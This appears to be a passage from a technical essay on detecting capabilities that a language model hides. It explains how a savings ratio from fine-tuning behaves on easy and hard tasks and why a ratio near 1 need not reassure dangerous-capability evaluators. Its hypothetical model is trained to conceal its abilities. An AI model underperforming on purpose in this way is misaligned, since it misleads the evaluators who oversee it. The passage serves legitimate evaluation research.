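Some tasks are so easy to learn that no measurement schedule will help. Suppose a developer has trained the invented 1-billion-parameter model to hide its abilities, and undoing this takes 10 million tokens of fine-tuning for any ability. A from-scratch model needs 2 billion tokens to learn chess and 20 million to learn to reverse strings. The savings ratio is then 200 for chess and 2 for string reversal, although the model could do both all along. The ratio can never exceed the number of tokens needed to learn the task from scratch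 divided by the number needed to undo the concealment, so a task that any network learns quickly will always give a small ratio.

Easy tests have the same effect on scores. Rothermel and colleagues left a network mostly frozen at random values, and it still scored 98.0% on handwritten digits, so pretraining could barely improve the score. Its benefit was much clearer on their harder task of classifying photographs one pixel at a time.

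A ratio near 1 shouldn't reassure an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities. If the from-scratch cost is low, someone with little money could teach the skill to almost any model, so it hardly matters whether this one already had it.
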